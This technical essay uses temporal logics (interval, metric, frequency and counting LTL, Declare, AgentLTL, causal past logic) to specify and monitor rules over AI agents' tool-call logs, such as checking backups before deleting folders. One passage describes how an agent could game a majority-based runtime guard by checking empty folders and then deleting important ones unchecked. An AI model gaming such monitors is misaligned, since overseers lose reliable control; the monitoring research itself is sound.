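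Halpern and Shoham turned Allen's relations into a logic with one operator for each relation except equality. *Interval vs. Point Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Bozzelli, Molinari and colleagues, 2017) gives the definitions below. Each formula is true or false of an interval [x, y]. For example, ⟨D⟩φ is true of [x, y] if φ is true of some other interval [v, z] in the position listed for ⟨D⟩. In the last column, [x, y] is a backup job and φ describes a deletion job.

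| Relation | Operator | Condition | Question about the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | ⟨L⟩φ | y < v | Did a deletion start some time after the backup finished? |
| meets | ⟨A⟩φ | y = v | Did a deletion start at the moment the backup finished? |
| overlaps | ⟨O⟩φ | x < v < y < z | Did a deletion start during the backup and outlast it? |
| contains | ⟨D⟩φ | x < v and z < y | Did a deletion start and finish while the backup was running? |
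| started-by | ⟨B⟩φ | x = v and z < y | Did a deletion start together with the backup and finish sooner? |
| finished-by | ⟨E⟩φ | x < v and y = z | Did a deletion start later and finish together with the backup? |

The six inverse operators cover the remaining cases, such as a deletion that was already under way when the backup started. One timestamp per call is not enough to settle most of these questions, so the log needs the times of both the request and the result.

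Ben Moszkowski's interval temporal logic, from the 1980s, is built around an operator called *chop*. The formula *A; B* is true of an interval if the interval splits into a first part that satisfies *A* and a second part that satisfies *B*. This is a natural way to describe phases, such as an agent first only reading and then only deleting. However, the two parts share a state. *A Hierarchical Analysis of Propositional Temporal Logic Based on Intervals*, for example, includes a proof that joins two intervals at a common state. If each state is one tool call, "only reads; only deletes" is false of the sequence read, read, delete, because the shared state would have to be both a read and a deletion. The specification has to allow for a transition between the phases.

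Other interval logics can measure length. The survey *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) gives an example from the Duration Calculus, □(⌈occ⌉ ⇒ ℓ ≤ 100), where ℓ is the length of an interval. The formula holds if every interval throughout which a client occupies a resource is at most 100 time units long. An operator could use a similar formula to limit how long an agent may hold a lock on a folder.

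For a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", one can keep evaluating formulas at steps and attach a bound to the operators, as metric temporal logic does. Let tᵢ be the time of step i in minutes. Then O≤10 φ holds at step i if φ holds at some step j ≤ i with tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ 10, and the rule

G ∀x (delete(x) → O≤10 check(x))

requires a check of the folder in the ten minutes before its deletion. The monitor for the plain backup rule stored one bit per folder. For this one it stores the time of the latest successful check instead, since an older check can't satisfy the bound if the latest one doesn't.

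A time bound can also turn a rule into a safety property. The rule that the agent must check the backup at some time after each deletion is not a safety property, because the agent can always check later. If the agent must check within ten minutes of each deletion, nothing it does after missing that deadline can repair the violation.

Bozzelli and colleagues compared the expressive power of the Halpern–Shoham interval logic with that of LTL, assuming that a basic proposition holds over an interval exactly when it holds at every state in it. Over single infinite computations, where time does not branch, the two logics can express the same properties. But the interval logic is at least exponentially more succinct, so some properties that need enormous LTL formulas have short interval formulas. Someone auditing one agent's steps in order would therefore probably choose intervals for convenience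 rather than for expressive power.

### Where episodes and intervals differ

Formally, an interval is just a pair of endpoints. Suppose a scheduler starts two agents at 9:00 and stops both at 9:10. One agent deletes a folder without checking that it is backed up, and the other doesn't. These two episodes have the same interval. If "violates the backup rule" is a label on intervals, that interval must both have the label and lack it.

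Episodes can also have gaps. An agent might ask a person for approval in the evening and continue the next morning, while other agents work through the night. The interval from its first step to its last then also includes every step the other agents took overnight. The length of an episode is ambiguous too. Adams's inspection of 1 October took seven hours by the clock and six hours of work. Androutsopoulos notes that English speakers sometimes use "for" with the total of separate periods, like the six hours here, and that TOP cannot express this reading. Anyone who reports how long an agent spent on a task has to say whether that includes time spent waiting.

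The homogeneity that made "was inspecting" easy to handle fails for most properties of a whole episode. E1 in the backup log satisfies the backup rule, but its last two steps, "check C, delete A", would violate it as a separate trace, because the check of A came one step earlier. E2 violates the rule, but its first two steps, "check B, delete B", satisfy it. Compliance therefore can't be a basic proposition of the kind Bozzelli and colleagues assume. One can still define it by a formula over smaller facts, but the formula must start at the right step, which requires knowing where the episode begins.

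Finally, any two moments on a timeline have an order, but the order of two episodes may not matter. If testers run a hundred tasks, each in its own copy of the same environment, it makes no difference which finished first. Shuffling the rows of the backup log leaves all four of its counts unchanged.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) defines a "behavioural episode" in a way that is partly consistent with this. The definition is intended for analysing assistants that stay with a user all day and must decide for themselves when to act. An episode is a contiguous segment of behaviour that forms one organised unit, and its boundaries are not set by an arbitrary time window. It begins when one of the agent's intentions becomes active and ends when that intention is satisfied, suspended, inhibited or dormant again.

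Such a definition is useful where no single task marks off the run. But since it makes episodes contiguous and ends them at a suspension, it would presumably split Adams's inspection at the lunch break, whereas an identifier keeps the two halves together. It also relies on when an intention becomes active, which a record of tool calls doesn't contain. Ferreira counts deliberately refraining from action as behaviour too, so an episode might include no tool calls. The paper reports no experiments, and we don't yet know whether two people would divide the same log in the same places. The run identifier is cruder, but it gives everybody the same division.

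### The backup log on one timeline

Ignoring the episodes and evaluating the backup rule on a single trace of all 23 steps doesn't change the result for most deletions, because the agent checked those folders earlier in the same episode. The deletion of D in E4 still fails, because the agent didn't check D in any other episode. The remaining case is folder C, which the agent checked in E1 and deleted in E2.

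| Order of E1 and E2 | Is there a check of C before its deletion? | Deletions with an earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| kept as separate traces | no | 8 of 10 |
| E1 first, joined | yes | 9 of 10 |
| E2 first, joined | no | 8 of 10 |

The five episodes can run one after another in 120 different orders. The agent behaves identically in all of them, but E1 comes before E2 in only half, so half the orders give 9 and half give 8.

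If E1 and E2 run at the same time, the outcome depends on the order in which their steps interleave. Two sequences of three steps can interleave in 20 ways. The check of C comes before the deletion of C in 16 of them and after it in the other four. A slow network connection could therefore affect whether the agent passes a threshold of 90%.

Episode identifiers repair this as they repaired the inspection query. With the episode as an extra argument, the rule

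G ∀e ∀x (delete(e, x) → O check(e, x))

gives 8 of 10 on the joined trace, whatever the order. Someone who does want earlier episodes to count can write O ∃f check(f, x) on the right-hand side, where f may be any episode.

Which of these is right depends partly on whether C is the same folder in both episodes. Test environments often start each task from a fresh copy of the files, in which case the check in E1 applied to one copy and the deletion in E2 to another that shares only its name. On a company's live file server there is only one folder C, and a backup that existed at ten o'clock quite likely still exists at eleven.

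Whether a check in E1 counts for a deletion in E2 also depends on what the rule is supposed to detect. If the rule is about lost data, a recent check by anyone lowers the risk. If it is about the agent's care, the check in E1 is relevant only if the agent knew its result in E2. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory didn't know the result, so if C had a backup, that was luck. If the agent keeps notes between tasks and read there that C had a backup, it seems harsh to count the deletion as unchecked. A strict operator may still prefer a fresh check every time, since notes go out of date.

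Keeping the episodes entirely apart has a cost of its own. Suppose the agent checks folder B, a second agent then writes new files to B, and the first agent deletes it. The "since" version of the rule, which forbids changes between check and deletion, is satisfied in the first agent's trace, because the write belongs to a different episode. To detect the problem one needs the common timeline and the identifiers together:

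G ∀e ∀x (delete(e, x) → ((¬∃f write(f, x)) S check(e, x))).

The check must come from the agent's own episode and be more recent than the last write to the folder by any episode. This seems a reasonable default for agents that share a file system, at least when the log reliably records the order of operations on the same folder.

### The order of events among several agents

When several agents run on different machines, their events are hard to order reliably. The machines' clocks differ slightly, and on a busy system many events can carry the same timestamp. Rutgers University's lecture notes *Logical clocks* raise the more basic objection that timestamps may impose an order on events that have no causal connection.

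Lamport's *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* (1978) defines "happened before" without a clock. If the same process carries out two events, the earlier one happened before the later one. Sending a message happened before receiving it. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c. If neither of two events happened before the other, they are *concurrent*. The relation is a partial order because it leaves concurrent events unordered. The paper also gives an algorithm that uses logical clocks to arrange all events in one sequence consistent with the partial order. The sequence helps coordinate machines, but its order for concurrent events is a convention.

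Suppose two agents carry out E1 and E2 and exchange no messages. The check of C and the deletion of C are then concurrent. A tool that sorts the log into a single sequence has to put one of them first, and it gets 9 or 8 depending on which it puts first. Suppose instead that the first agent sends the second a message right after checking C, and the second receives it before deleting C. The check then comes before the deletion in every permissible sequence. If the first agent sends the message between checking A and checking C, the check and deletion of C are concurrent again.

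Agents can also pass information without sending messages, for example when one agent writes a file and another reads it. A log that records only messages omits these exchanges, so too many events will appear concurrent.

### A merge decision in Causal Past Logic

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, builds a temporal logic on this order. The logic belongs to ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes one workflow for a group of agents and the software derives each agent's part. When an agent has to choose a branch, it evaluates a formula called a guard, which may refer to the past of other agents as far as it is *causally visible*, meaning that it happened before the current event. The main operators work as follows:

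- @A(φ) holds at an event if φ holds at agent A's latest visible event. If no event of A is visible, it is false.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at A's latest visible event.
- Y ("yesterday") and S ("since") have their usual meaning, but they move only along the events of the agent at which one evaluates them.

"Once" then has a counterpart for other agents' histories. The formula @A(true S φ) holds if some visible event of A satisfied φ.

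Bollig's example is a code review. An agent called TestRunner tests a patch, another called Security scans it for vulnerabilities, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. Both reviewers may send an update after their first report. TestRunner's part of the guard is

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The first half requires that TestRunner's latest visible event concerns the patch the Committer is considering. The second half requires a pass with no failure or new review after it. Security's part has the same form. The table shows a possible history for patch 7, modelled on the case Bollig describes.

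| TestRunner event | candidate | status | Does the "since" formula hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. starts the review | 7 | pending | no |
| 2. required tests pass | 7 | passed | yes |
| 3. sends its report | 7 | passed | yes |
| 4. begins further tests | 7 | checking | yes |
| 5. finds a failure | 7 | failed | no |
| 6. sends an update | 7 | failed | no |

When the Committer decides, it has received the report from event 3, but the update from event 6 is still in transit. TestRunner's latest visible event is therefore event 3. The candidate is 7, as required, and the "since" formula holds there, so this part of the guard is true. If Security's part is also true, the Committer merges the patch.

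As Bollig points out, a monitor that read a single log ordered by sending time would find the failure before the decision and block the merge. An engineer who wants to know why the faulty patch went through will need the whole timeline. But the Committer could not have known about the failure, so the merge is not evidence that it ignores test results. A practical weakness of the causal reading is that it allows the merge when the failure report arrives late. If a bad merge would do serious harm, the workflow could make the Committer ask TestRunner for its current status first, which shortens the period in which a failure can go unnoticed but does not eliminate it.

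The "pending" status solves the same problem as the identifier in the aircraft database. Without it, TestRunner could move on to patch 8 by changing its status directly from "passed" to "checking". The candidate would then be 8, but the "since" formula would still hold because of the pass for patch 7, so the guard would let the Committer merge patch 8 before its tests had finished. Bollig avoids this by having TestRunner set the new candidate and the status "pending" in a single event, which starts a new review episode and cancels the old pass. This works as long as each reviewer handles one patch at a time. For simultaneous reviews, Bollig uses separate reviewers or stores the state separately for each patch.

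The Committer does not need to see TestRunner's full history. Each agent updates the truth values of the formulas at its own events, using the same step-by-step rule for "since" as Havelund and Roşu's monitors, and attaches the latest values to every message it sends. It also attaches a *vector clock*, a list of how many events of each agent are in its causal past. The receiver compares this list with its own and copies the sender's values for the agents about which the sender has more recent information. Old messages that arrive late therefore cannot overwrite newer values. Bollig proved that the result always agrees with the definition of the guard, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

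Writing such a guard correctly takes some care about whose history an operator follows. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write a workflow in which a pass stays valid during further checks, a failure cancels it and a later pass restores it. In one of three runs, the agent put "since" outside the @ operator, so "since" followed the history of the agent making the decision. An agent that hears nothing until the status has changed from "passed" to "checking" would then find no pass. The coding agent found the mistake through its own tests and corrected the guard. All three final versions gave the expected result on all 27 possible histories of three updates, though the task did not involve separate review episodes.

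The code-review guard adds little overhead. With four agents, the monitor takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, not counting the time to encode and send the data, and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a synthetic test with a larger formula, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message. Real groups can be far larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If the growth in the synthetic test stayed linear, each message among 1,200 agents would carry about 0.6 megabytes of monitoring data. Bollig notes that the clocks need entries only for agents that the guards name, which would reduce the data for a guard about two reviewers but not for one that tests whether *any* agent has checked a folder.

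An auditor with a stored log can avoid this traffic by computing the causal order afterwards, provided the log shows which sent message each receipt belongs to. A shared message board makes this harder, because many agents can read one post, while Bollig's model allows each message only one receiver. If the board is treated as a participant that receives posts and sends them to readers, its events form a sequence, so everything posted before an agent's visit would count as visible to that agent, including posts it never opened. An auditor can find out what an agent could have known when it deleted a folder only if the log records which posts the agent read.

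## "Usually" as a temporal operator

So far, deciding whether the agent usually checks before deleting has meant evaluating a formula at each deletion, then counting the results outside the logic. One could instead add an operator for "usually" to the logic, alongside "until" and "since". Logicians have proposed several such operators. Some make sense only on runs that never end. Others do count, but for most of these no algorithm can tell in general whether a set of rules is consistent.

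### What "until" and "since" can express

In his 1968 doctoral thesis, the logician Hans Kamp compared two ways of describing a timeline. Temporal logic uses operators. First-order logic uses variables for moments, the quantifiers "some moment" and "every moment", and the relation "earlier than". For a single folder, the backup rule is G(delete → O check) in temporal logic and

∀t (delete(t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ check(s)))

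in first-order logic. By Kamp's theorem, anything first-order logic can express about a moment can also be expressed with just "until" and "since", and vice versa, provided that time is ordered like the natural numbers or the real numbers. De Giacomo and Vardi's result about the power of LTLf is the counterpart for sequences that end. Rabinovich, in *The Expressive Power of Temporal and First-Order Metric Logics*, credits Kamp's theorem with making the logic of "until" and "since" the standard linear temporal logic.

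Kamp also gave "mostly" and "usually" as examples of words that this logic can't represent. His reason, which Rabinovich quotes in *An Unusual Temporal Logic*, was that their meanings essentially involve "a measure on time". First-order logic can compare two moments, but it has no general way to compare the sizes of two sets of moments.

### Three meanings of "unusual"

Rabinovich set out to add the missing operator for an infinite sequence of steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. He starts from "unusual", and something is usual if the steps where it fails form an unusual set. He gives three natural meanings for "P is unusual":

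- P holds at only finitely many steps.
- P has density zero, which means that the share of steps up to n at which P holds tends to 0 as n grows.
- The sum of 1/(p + 1), taken over all steps p at which P holds, is finite.

These come apart on simple examples.

| Steps at which P holds | Finitely many? | Density zero? | Finite sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 only | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | no | yes | yes |
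| the prime numbers | no | yes | no |
| every hundredth step | no | no | no |

First-order logic can already express the first meaning, as "from some moment on, P never holds". It can't express the other two.

Instead of choosing one, Rabinovich lists conditions that any reasonable meaning should satisfy. An *unusual family* on a set X of steps is a collection Q of subsets of X such that:

1. The empty set belongs to Q, and X itself does not.
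2. Every subset of a member of Q belongs to Q.
3. The union of two members of Q belongs to Q.
4. Every finite subset of X belongs to Q.

The new operator ⟨Q⟩φ is true if the set of steps at which φ holds belongs to Q. "Usually φ" is therefore written ⟨Q⟩¬φ, which is true if the set of steps at which φ fails belongs to Q. Because ⟨Q⟩φ depends on the whole timeline, it is true at every step or at none.

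All three meanings satisfy the conditions, but so do some stranger ones. One of Rabinovich's examples is the family of all sets that contain only finitely many even numbers. Under that family, something that happens at every odd step counts as unusual, even though it happens half the time. The conditions are assumptions his theorem needs, so they shouldn't be read as a definition of the English word "usually".

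### Why the operator is enough

The corresponding addition to first-order logic is a generalized quantifier, (Qt). The formula (Qt)φ is true when the set of moments t that satisfy φ is unusual. Rabinovich's main theorem is that, for every unusual family on the natural numbers, temporal logic with "until", "since" and ⟨Q⟩ can express exactly what first-order logic with (Qt) can. An algorithm translates between the two logics, and the translation is the same for every Q.

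Translating the operator into the quantifier is easy. The reverse translation is surprising, because the quantifier can apply to a formula that mentions a second moment z. For example, it can express that deletions at moments t with a check from z up to t are unusual. Which deletions qualify depends on z, whereas ⟨Q⟩delete covers all deletions.

There are two cases. If no check occurs from z on, then no deletion qualifies, and the empty set is unusual. If a check does occur, every deletion after it qualifies. The qualifying deletions are then all deletions except finitely many, and by conditions 2, 3 and 4 a finite difference never changes whether a set is unusual. So the whole statement is true at z exactly when

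¬F check ∨ ⟨Q⟩delete

is true there, and this formula uses only temporal operators.

The proof generalises this argument. It builds on an earlier and simpler proof of the original theorem, which Rabinovich (2014) gave in *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem*. The idea is to rewrite every first-order formula as a list of alternative patterns. A pattern is a finite row of moments in order, with one condition for each moment and one for each gap between them. "Until" and "since" can express any pattern that describes a single given moment. It remains to show that putting (Qt) in front of a pattern gives something that is again a list of patterns:

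- If t does not occur in the pattern, the set of qualifying moments is either empty or everything, so the new formula just negates the pattern.
- If t has to come before some other given moment, only finitely many moments qualify, and the new formula is true.
- If t comes last, the argument about deletions applies. An induction on the number of moments takes care of the conditions on the gaps.

Condition 3 is needed throughout, since it guarantees that "A or B" is unusual exactly when A and B both are.

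Rabinovich reports that, for the three meanings above and four others, deciding whether any sequence satisfies a formula with this operator is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. A formula is satisfiable under the density-zero meaning exactly when it is satisfiable under the finite-sum meaning.

### What happens on a finite log

The backup log has 23 steps. Condition 4 requires the set of all 23 steps to be unusual, but condition 1 forbids this. The same contradiction arises on every finite log, so no finite log has an unusual family.

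Dropping condition 4 removes the contradiction, but the result isn't a useful "usually". On a finite log, the union M of all members of Q is itself a member by condition 3, and so are all its subsets by condition 2. Q therefore consists of exactly the subsets of M, and "usually φ" means that φ holds at every step outside M. This is "always" with a fixed list of excused steps. If M contains only the deletion of D in E4, that failure is excused but the deletion of C in E2 is not, however many other deletions the agent got right.

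Another option is to treat the log as the beginning of an infinite run. The recorded steps then have no influence on the verdict, because any finite number of failures is unusual, so the verdict depends entirely on how we assume the run continues. If the last step repeats forever, "usually p" is true exactly when the predicate p holds at that step, as with G F p on finite traces. If all 23 steps repeat in a loop, a single failure recurs every 23 steps. That is not unusual in any of the three senses, so "usually p" becomes equivalent to "always p".

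Density zero is a demanding standard even for an infinite run. An agent that fails at every hundredth step succeeds 99% of the time, but its failures have density 1/100, so by this standard it does not "usually" succeed. Although Lewis grouped "usually" with "almost always", few people would deny that this agent usually succeeds.

The obvious alternative, calling something unusual if it happens in less than half of the cases, breaks condition 3. Suppose an agent makes ten deletions, skips the backup check in four of them and fails to ask for approval in four others. Each lapse occurs in only 40% of the deletions, but 80% have one or the other. The agent usually checks and usually asks, but does both in only two of the ten deletions. An agent that always follows each of several rules always follows all of them, but this inference fails if we relax "always" to "usually" in the majority sense.

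Rabinovich's operator also has no place for a restrictor. He notes that the logic cannot express "It is unusual that the weather is sunny when it rains", and that doing so would require a two-place operator. "The agent usually checks before deleting" has the same structure. Writing it as "usually, delete → O check" repeats the horse-sale mistake in an extreme form. An agent that deletes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and never checks, satisfies the formula under the density reading because its deletions have density zero.

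### Frequency LTL

Other logics do count. Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012), in *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic*, relaxed the "until" operator. Their version, written here as φ U≥c ψ, requires φ to hold at only a share c of the steps before ψ, instead of at all of them. If steps are numbered from 0, the formula is true when there is a step n such that

- ψ holds at n, and
- φ holds at no fewer than c × n of the n steps before it.

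They illustrate the definition with p U≥1/2 q on the sequence r, q, p, p, q, q, followed by r forever. Counting from 0, q holds at steps 1, 4 and 5. Before step 1, p has held at 0 of 1 steps, which is too few. Before step 4, it has held at 2 of 4, which is enough to make the formula true. Before step 5, it has held at only 2 of 5, but the formula requires only one suitable step. If ψ were "the agent reports progress", the agent would therefore be judged at whichever report came at the most favourable time. Bollig and colleagues also consider a version that uses only the first step where ψ holds.

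To cover a whole log, one can add a final step at which a predicate "end" is true. Let "ok" mean that delete(x) → O check(x) holds for every x, evaluated within each episode. Then

ok U≥0.9 end

is true of the backup log, since ok holds at 21 of the 23 steps. The paper's motivating example is a system that must meet its deadlines in at least 95% of all *cases*, but the operator counts steps, so the vacuous successes are back. The remedy is to label each deletion as checked or unchecked first and then remove all other steps. On the ten steps that remain, checked U≥0.9 end is false, because eight is less than nine.

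Bollig and colleagues proved that satisfiability, the question of whether any sequence makes a given formula true, is undecidable for this logic because the operator can force two counts to be equal. If a and b never hold together, and each holds at at least half of the steps up to some point, then each holds at exactly half. With such equations, a formula can describe the run of a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts.

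Paul Gastin pointed out a mistake in the original proof, which *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) corrects. The theorem still holds, and *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) shows that a much smaller logic is also undecidable. Its only temporal operators are F and a past-majority operator, which is true at a step if φ held at at least half of the earlier steps. Even on finite traces and without "next" and "until", satisfiability is undecidable, and so is model checking, which checks the possible runs of a modelled system against a formula.

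Bollig and colleagues show that satisfiability becomes decidable if formulas never negate the frequency operator or nest it in its own left-hand side, because the problem then reduces to systems of linear inequalities. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) restricts the system instead of the formula, and recovers decidability for models in which each state belongs to at most one simple loop. Models of tool-using agents will rarely have this form, since an agent can often leave a state and return to it in several ways.

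Auditors can still check a finished log, because it is one finite sequence and a program can evaluate any of these formulas on it by counting. The undecidability affects the people who write the rules. No tool can always detect when a set of "usually" rules is contradictory, or always determine whether every possible run of a modelled agent complies.

### Counting LTL

Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, attach a constraint on absolute numbers to "until". The formula φ U[C] ψ is true if ψ holds at some step, φ holds at every step before it, and the numbers of earlier steps at which certain formulas hold satisfy C. F[C] ψ is short for true U[C] ψ. Their example concerns two processes that share a resource:

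G(req₁ → F[#cs₂ ≤ 5] cs₁).

Whenever process 1 requests the resource, it eventually gets access, and process 2 gets access at most five times in between. For the backup log with its end marker, ¬F[#unchecked ≥ 3] end means that the agent made at most two unchecked deletions. The formula holds for this log.

Counting formulas of this kind add no expressive power to LTL, since checking them only requires counting up to a constant fixed in advance. But they can be much shorter than equivalent LTL formulas. For example, a short counting formula can state that some stretch of a run contains k occurrences of a and none of b. Laroussinie and colleagues show that any equivalent LTL formula must nest its operators at least k − 1 deep. When k is written in binary, each extra digit roughly doubles that depth. Satisfiability and model checking remain decidable but are EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst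 case they need exponentially more memory than LTL appears to need.

"More than half of the deletions were checked" compares two counts that can both keep growing. It requires a constraint with subtraction:

F[#checked − #unchecked > 0] end.

This gives the right restrictor without removing any steps, because a step with no deletion adds to neither count. However, Laroussinie and colleagues prove that both problems become undecidable once constraints can subtract one count from another. For the backup claim, "mostly checked" needs this undecidable extension, while "at most two unchecked deletions" can be expressed in the decidable logic without subtraction.

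*A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) compares many logics of this kind. One has a two-place frequency operator, which gives the share of the times satisfying ψ at which φ also holds. The backup claim needs an operator of this form, but that logic is designed for models of random systems.

### Why no prefix settles "usually"

The unrestricted backup rule was a safety property, so no later action could undo the violation caused by deleting C. The table tracks the claim that the agent checked before more than half of its deletions. It covers episodes E1, E2, E4 and E5, in that order, and omits E3, which has no deletions. Each check still counts only within its own episode.

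| Deletion | Checked so far | More than half? | Verdict if there will be exactly ten deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in E1 | 1/1 | yes | undecided |
| B in E2 | 2/2 | yes | undecided |
| C in E2 | 2/3 | yes | undecided |
| D in E4 | 2/4 | no | undecided |
| first in E5 | 3/5 | yes | undecided |
| second in E5 | 4/6 | yes | undecided |
| third in E5 | 5/7 | yes | undecided |
| fourth in E5 | 6/8 | yes | satisfied |
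| fifth in E5 | 7/9 | yes | satisfied |
| sixth in E5 | 8/10 | yes | satisfied |

The claim becomes false at the fourth deletion and true again at the fifth. It can keep changing indefinitely, because after any number of deletions, enough further checked ones will restore the majority and enough unchecked ones will destroy it. There is therefore no bad prefix, so the claim is not a safety property. There is no good prefix either, so a monitor with three verdicts has to report "undecided" as long as further deletions are possible.

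The same is true of other thresholds between 0% and 100%, though recovery can take longer. For "at least 90%", one unchecked deletion cancels nine checked ones. The backup log has a balance of 8 − 9 × 2 = −10, so the agent would need ten more checked deletions in a row to reach 18 of 20.

Only the last column of the table assumes that the total is known. Antonelli and colleagues designed their logic for this situation. In their example, a system generates six pictures of engineers, of which three should show men and three women. If the first three all show men, the next three can still balance the collection, but if the first four do, no continuation can. A known total turns a proportion into an absolute number. "More than half of ten" means "at least six", which the agent reaches at its eighth deletion, and "at least 90% of ten" means "at most one failure", which the deletion of D rules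 out.

An attainable outcome can still be unlikely. If the picture generator produces a man 75% of the time, independently each time, the chance that the next three pictures after three men are all women is one in 64.

Whether the total is known in advance depends on what one counts. The developers of a test suite decide how many tasks it contains, but the agent decides how many folders to delete. In a suite of 100 tasks, the claim that most episodes comply is settled as soon as 51 of them do, whereas the claim that most deletions comply may remain undecided until the last episode ends.

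Requiring the majority to hold after every deletion, not just at the end, would make "usually" a safety property, because a violation would then be final. But the result would depend on the order of the episodes, which often has no significance. In the table's order, the agent violates this rule when it deletes D. If E5 came first, the share would never fall below 80%, and if E4 came first, the agent would violate the rule at its first deletion.

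A guard that enforced such a rule while the agent runs would also let it delete five folders without a check after the six checked deletions in E5, since 6 of 11 is still a majority. An agent could check before deleting many empty folders, then delete important ones without checking. "Always" or a fixed limit on failures is the better rule for blocking deletions as they happen.

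## Rules over tool calls in Declare and AgentLTL

Companies were checking temporal rules against their logs years before language models could call tools. In process mining, a log holds one trace for each case a business handled, such as one patient's treatment. In 2007 Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst introduced Declare, a language for stating rules about such traces. Declare allows anything the rules don't forbid, which suits work like medical care, where staff have to use their judgement.

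Declare consists of templates, which are formulas with blanks for the activities. Two of them cover the rules discussed so far:

- response(a, b) is G(a → F b): whenever a occurs, b occurs then or later.
- precedence(a, b) is G(a → O b): whenever a occurs, b has occurred by then.

In *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023) give a clinical example of precedence, in which a doctor may prescribe a certain combination of drugs only after an electrocardiogram and an enzyme test. The backup rule is precedence(delete, check), with one copy of the rule for each folder. The rule that the agent must check after deleting is response(delete, check).

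### Triggers and targets

A rule in this form can hold without ever being triggered, a problem called vacuous satisfaction that process miners encountered early. In *Interestingness of traces in declarative process mining*, Cecconi, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2018) observed that people usually write temporal rules as if-statements and know which part is the condition. Their approach, Janus, keeps that information by storing a rule as a pair of formulas, an *activator* and a *target*. The target may refer to earlier or later events in the trace.

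In the backup rule, the activator delete(x) is the restrictor and the target O check(x) is the scope. As in Belnap's analysis of conditionals, the rule does not apply to steps where the activator is false.

The activator determines which of the earlier counts one gets. The activator delete(x) gives the number of deletions. An activator that is true at every step, with the whole implication as the target, gives the number of steps. The activator "this is the first step of the trace", with the complete formula G(…) as the target, gives the number of episodes. Cecconi and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

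### Support and confidence

Process miners summarise such counts with two measures borrowed from market research on which products people buy together. *Support* is meant to show how much of the log a rule covers, and *confidence* how reliably the target holds once the activator does. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) noted two competing definitions of each measure, and there are now more.

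- By event, support is the share of all steps at which activator and target both hold, as in *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (2021). Confidence is the share of activated steps at which the target holds.
- By trace, *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) divides the number of satisfied traces by the number of all traces for support, and by the number of activated traces for confidence. Judging by the worked examples there, vacuous successes don't count as satisfied.
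- An older definition, used in *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019), gives the name "support" to the share of activations that are satisfied. It obtains confidence by multiplying this figure by the share of traces with at least one activation.

Applied to the backup log, they give the following figures. The second row is a variant of the event count, explained below.

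| Definition | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| by event, all steps pooled | 8/23 = 35% | 8/10 = 80% |
| by event, episodes weighted equally | 23% | 58% |
| by trace | 2/5 = 40% | 2/4 = 50% |
| older definition | 8/10 = 80% | 0.8 × 4/5 = 64% |

The backup rule's event confidence is therefore 80%, the same figure as the earlier deletion count. Under the older definition, this figure is the support.

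Cecconi and colleagues treat a log as a sample of traces from a generating process, so they weight every trace equally, regardless of length. They compute the share of activated steps and the share of satisfied steps within each trace, then average each share over the log. In their worked example, confidence is the ratio of the two averages.

| Episode | Steps | Share that are deletions | Share that are checked deletions |
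|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| E2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| E3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| E5 | 12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Dividing 0.23 by 0.40 gives a confidence of 58%. This limits the influence of E5, but it also makes confidence depend on irrelevant steps again, because each file the agent reads reduces deletions as a share of the steps in that episode. With twelve extra reads in E5, confidence would fall to 52% even though the deletions were the same.

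Averaging confidence across several rules can also be misleading. Suppose one rule is activated 100 times and always satisfied, while another is activated twice and violated once. Cecconi and colleagues point out that the rules' average confidence is 75%, even though only one of 102 activations went wrong. Requiring both rules at once is too coarse, because a trace with one violation then looks the same as a trace with fifty. The researchers prefer to measure a set of rules at the level of individual events. AgentLTL, a Declare-inspired rule language for agents, handles this differently.

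### Tool calls, arguments and quantifiers in AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, designed a language in which the same rules can score a finished run, block calls during a run, or supply the reward for training a model. A step is a tuple

cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i)

with the name of the tool, the arguments, the result and the position, counted from 0. The first step of E2 would be something like (check, {folder: B}, "backup found", 0). The model's reasoning is not part of the tuple.

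The built-in predicates include the following:

- Called(t): the agent called tool t.
- CalledWith(t, a): the agent called t with the arguments a, possibly among others. CalledWithResult also compares the result.
- CalledN(t, n, =): the agent called t exactly n times. Other comparisons are possible.
- Before(t₁, t₂): the first call to t₁ came before the first call to t₂. If either tool was never called, this is false.
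- InOrder(T): the calls in the list T occurred in that order, possibly with others in between.
- BranchCalled(t⁺, t⁻): the agent called t⁺ and did not call t⁻.

Users can add their own predicates as functions of the trace and the current position. The temporal operators are "next", "until", F, G, "weak until" and "release". There are no past operators.

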